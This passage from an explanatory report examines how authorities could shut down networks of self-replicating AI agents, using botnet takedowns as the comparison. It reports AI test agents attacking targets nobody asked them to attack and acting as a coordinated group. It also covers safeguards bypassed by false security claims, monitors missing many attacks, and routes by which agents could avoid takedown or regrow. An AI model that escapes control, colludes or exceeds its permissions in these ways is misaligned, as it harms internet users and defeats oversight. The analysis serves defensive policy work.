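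To keep defenders out, agents would have to check who sent each message. Each agent could sign its messages with a private key and ignore messages from any key that isn't on an approved list. If a single server keeps the list, that server is a hub, and defenders who seized it could revoke every key or add their own. Agents could instead vouch for one another, for example by signing the keys of the copies they make. Defenders would then have no list to seize, and would need to capture a machine, copy its key and pose as that agent until the others noticed.

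Even a perfect sinkhole might leave some agents working. A computer infected with Sality got no new programs to install once it lost its peers, but an agent with a model on its own machine can keep choosing targets. Isolation would hinder the weaker machines more in a network like the experimental worm's, where they had to send their prompts to machines that could run the model.

### Domain seizure needs names the agents cannot replace

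Conficker generated 50,000 domain names a day, which were hard to block, but the code that generated them was fixed, so analysts could calculate every name in advance. Agents could instead meet on any public website that accepts comments or edits. A court would hesitate to seize the domain of a site like Wikipedia just because some agents had written on it.

This freedom makes it harder for agents to find one another. If there are 1,000 suitable sites, two agents that each pick one at random have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the same one. Copies of the same model probably wouldn't pick at random, though. If 30 percent of them tried the same site first, any two would have a 9 percent chance of meeting there, and in a network of thousands, many agents would meet there at once. Defenders can download an open-weights model too, ask it many times where it would look, and watch the sites it names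 most often. That would resemble calculating a botnet's domain names, but it would fail if the agents had already agreed on a less obvious place.

A website may matter more as a source of the model. An AI worm could either carry its model from machine to machine or download it again from a public site, according to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a research post from Anthropic. The site could stop offering the file, and the worm would then have to carry the model.

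That would slow the worm down without stopping it. A model made up of 9 billion numbers, called parameters, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to four bits. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second could send that in half an hour. Internet providers might notice such transfers, since most malware is thousands of times smaller.

### Arrests need an operator whose absence matters

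The arrest of Pyotr Levashov seems to have ended the Kelihos botnet because nobody else rebuilt it. An arrest could also stop AI agents if one person paid for their servers, held their keys or gave them new instructions. It would do little to stop agents that could keep running without human help.

In a Foreign Affairs article, Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon expect more agents to be able to work without human support, because operators will be tempted to give agents more independence as they become more reliable. Such agents would be much harder to find and shut down. They could also lie dormant for long periods before deleting data on a large scale, so the operator might already be in prison when the attack began.

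Nobody ordered the July attack on Hugging Face. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, points out that a human who did the same thing would have committed a felony. But hacking laws generally require intent, and OpenAI's staff had meant only to run a test.

In other cases, police would first have to work out whose agents they were dealing with. RAND, an American research organization, ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need, because the answer would shape how other countries responded.

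An arrest could still help by giving police the operator's records. Ross Ulbricht's laptop held Silk Road's private key and a journal, and an agent operator's laptop might list rented servers, accounts and passwords.

### Remote removal needs a channel the software obeys

Police removed Emotet and Qakbot by sending commands that the malware already accepted. The ordinary software around an AI model might also accept remote commands, for example through an update channel, and whoever controlled that channel could shut down every copy. If the software had no such channel, or accepted only signed updates, police would have to get into each machine separately.

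Police would also need legal authority over those machines. Rule 41 lets one American judge approve searches across the United States, but it doesn't settle what American police may do to computers abroad. If agents were copying themselves, machines in a country that did nothing could reinfect machines that another country had cleaned.

Household devices would be especially hard to clean, because few people run antivirus programs on a smart oven or would notice if it were running unrelated software.

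### The leash that botnets never had

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, thinks agents have a different weakness. An ordinary botnet can take over vulnerable devices at little continuing cost, while a network of agents needs models and computing power. The company that runs a commercial model can monitor the requests and cut them off, and attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for computers to run it. Lee argues that either case gives defenders a clear means of restraint that they have never had over a botnet.

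The July incident supports Lee. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the model's weights never left OpenAI's computers.

Governments can also order a company to cut off access to its AI models. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it didn't define, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote in July that it had effectively disabled the models for every customer. No authority has been able to switch off a peer-to-peer botnet that way. But lawful users also lost access, as happened when Microsoft took over No-IP's domains.

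A more precise cutoff requires the company to know which requests come from hostile agents. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to break into computer systems, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming the job was legitimate security work.

Automated monitoring also misses attacks. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic showed its monitors 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time, and half of the attacks got past them every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary attacks would get through.

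After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told its responders to pause any activity that set off a monitor's alarm unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That is faster than any botnet takedown, but it applies only to agents that OpenAI is running.

### Open weights and stolen computers

Cutting off a commercial model may also just move the attackers elsewhere. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen attackers switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Sellers displaced from AlphaBay similarly moved to Dream Market.

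An AI agent that uses an open-weights model may still depend on a company for access to it. PROMPTSTEAL, malware used by the Russian state hacking group APT28, sent prompts to an open-weights model through Hugging Face, which could refuse them.

Agents could also rent computers of their own. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how an agent might pay a cloud company to run its model, or use the account of a customer who didn't notice. The cloud company could still disconnect the server, so Aguirre goes too far when he says there would then be "no one to turn you off." But the company would have to realize what the server was doing, and the agent's original developer could no longer help.

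Agents running on stolen computers would not need to pay anyone, which is the strongest reply to Lee. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubts that agents could find enough of these computers. He told the Associated Press in September that the most capable models need huge data centers and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host such models.

Zhou and Freeman tested much smaller models and cheaper machines, including internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps of copying themselves, but made mistakes when they had to do the whole sequence.

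A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small models able to spread this way might appear soon after.

Progress toward self-replication has been fast. In a study for Britain's AI Security Institute, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many parts of the task. Then, in 2026, Palisade Research reported that AI models had copied themselves to other machines without human help, according to Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

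Security specialists disagreed about how worrying Anthropic's experiments were. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to break into different devices.

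Thickstun's objection holds for the models that did the most damage in July, and Zhou and Freeman's results concern much weaker ones. The constraint is therefore strongest on the most capable agents. It could weaken if small models keep improving, or if agents on household devices break into data centers, which Anthropic thinks is possible.

### Regrowth after a takedown

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has 10,000 agents. Of these, 7,000 use a commercial model, 2,000 run an open-weights model on rented servers, and 1,000 run one on hijacked computers. If the AI company closes the accounts and the hosting companies disconnect the servers on the same day, this partial takedown removes 90 percent of the network and leaves the 1,000 agents on hijacked computers.

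If the survivors double every week, their number after t days is 1,000 × 2^(t/7). It reaches 10,000 after about 23 days (7 × log₂ 10). Zhou and Freeman expect a network on household devices to take days to double, so the table also includes a doubling time of three days.

| Result of the takedown | Agents left | Back to 10,000 if they double every 7 days | If they double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
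| All agents on commercial models and rented servers stop | 1,000 | 23 days | 10 days |
| 900 of those agents move to hijacked computers first | 1,900 | 17 days | 7 days |
| Defenders also clean 90% of the hijacked computers | 100 | 47 days | 20 days |

Moving even a tenth of the targeted agents in time would shorten the recovery by about a quarter. That is a reason to cut everything off at once, as the FBI and its partners did with GameOver Zeus.

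Cleaning 900 hijacked computers delays the network's recovery as much as cutting off the other 9,000 agents, because each step removes 90 percent of the agents that were left. But if growth then continues as before, one big operation only delays the recovery. To shrink the network permanently, defenders have to clean computers faster than it takes over new ones. A network that doubles every week grows by about 10 percent a day. If defenders removed 12 percent of its agents every day, it would halve about every 24 days.

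The example leaves out several things that would slow regrowth. The agents would run out of easy targets, and device makers might fix the flaws the agents had used. The new network would also be weaker than the old one, because all its agents would have to use models small enough to run on hijacked machines.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

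Amodei based the warning on the July incident and on how fast AI was improving. In his view, the OpenAI agents had worked as a devoted group, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and given up their own chances for the group's benefit. They did little damage, but a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He didn't explain step by step how the takeover would happen. He wanted AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

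Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea far-fetched for that reason. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

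Others question how much the July incident shows. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the security of OpenAI's test environments "extremely lax" and said the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who advises OpenAI on risk, considered the incident a case of negligence. These are good reasons not to treat the agents as unstoppable, but a company could be negligent again with a stronger model.

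Agents could also do great harm without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, the co-founder of the security company Doppel, said they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

The most believable part of Amodei's warning is the word "persistent." Almost a year after it appeared, Conficker still infected about seven million computers, though its code could not invent new attacks. Yet Conficker did not take over the internet, and no published experiment comes close to showing that agents could. The warning's timetable depends on continued rapid progress in AI. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood of AI models spreading autonomously is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

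### Emergency measures

Michael Vermeer, in a paper for RAND, looked at what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He considered only measures that it could in theory take alone, at short notice and with global reach:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth would damage electronics over a wide area, including equipment that had nothing to do with the AI.
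- **A global internet shutdown.** This would cut the agents off from each other, but the internet has no hub either. The variety of networks that Dhamani sees as an obstacle to a takeover would also make a shutdown difficult.
- **A specialized AI.** Defenders would release a program designed to find and disable the rogue one. It would have to enter privately owned computers in many countries, which would be remote removal on a scale that no court has approved.

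The three options Vermeer analyses might not work, and each could do a great deal of harm. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary, and it excludes more local measures, so it doesn't show that these are a government's only options. The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents to deal with hostile ones.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The 10,000-agent network belongs in the costly category, because defenders could shrink it if they cleaned computers quickly enough. Gruetzemacher argues that governments have to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI could attack if regaining control might be impossible.

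Rosen and Kraprayoon also want governments to act early. They call for technical defenses, stronger public institutions and new international norms, because existing laws weren't written for autonomous agents, according to *In Foreign Affairs*, a summary from their institute, IAPS.

Another proposal would strengthen Lee's leash. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested building AI chips that work only with a valid license. Authorities could then disable the chips in a data center even if its owner refused to help. Countries with access to the chips would have to agree on the system, and engineers would have to make it much harder to bypass. The licensing system would not affect agents running on ordinary processors in TV boxes.

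### Lawful networks of agents

Many networks of agents will have lawful purposes. Suppose thousands of people install a free agent program on their computers, and the agents contact one another directly to compare prices or arrange meetings, but a few owners use theirs for fraud. The botnet cases are a poor guide because these owners chose to install the program, so police could not justify deleting it from everyone's computer as help for victims.

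The file-sharing cases fit better. A publisher whose agent program has substantial lawful uses, and who doesn't encourage crime, could rely on the reasoning in the Betamax and *Grokster* rulings. But those were copyright cases, and courts may treat fraud or hacking differently. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), which Microsoft helped fund, concludes that the laws on contracts, defective products and acting on another person's behalf only partly settle who is responsible for harm that an agent causes.

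If a lawful network has a hub, such as Moltbook's website, a court could still order the hub closed. But people who had already installed an agent program such as OpenClaw could keep running it, as Gnutella's users did with their software.

It would usually be fairer to stop only the agents that cause harm. To do that, investigators have to connect an agent to its owner, which is difficult when one person can run thousands. Tang and Saadé recommend keeping records of who authorized an agent and what it was allowed to do, and withdrawing permission if its behavior becomes risky. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, already sells a switch that blocks the passwords and keys an agent needs to use other services. An operator can apply it to a single request, one agent or a whole company's account.

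But somebody has to issue those credentials, and a sole issuer would become a hub. It could exclude lawful users, as FastTrack's owners did when they cut off everyone using Morpheus. It would also attract thieves. A badly configured database at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million tokens that agents used to identify themselves, which could have let an outsider impersonate them. Several issuers would reduce both dangers, but then someone whose agent lost its credentials with one could apply to another.
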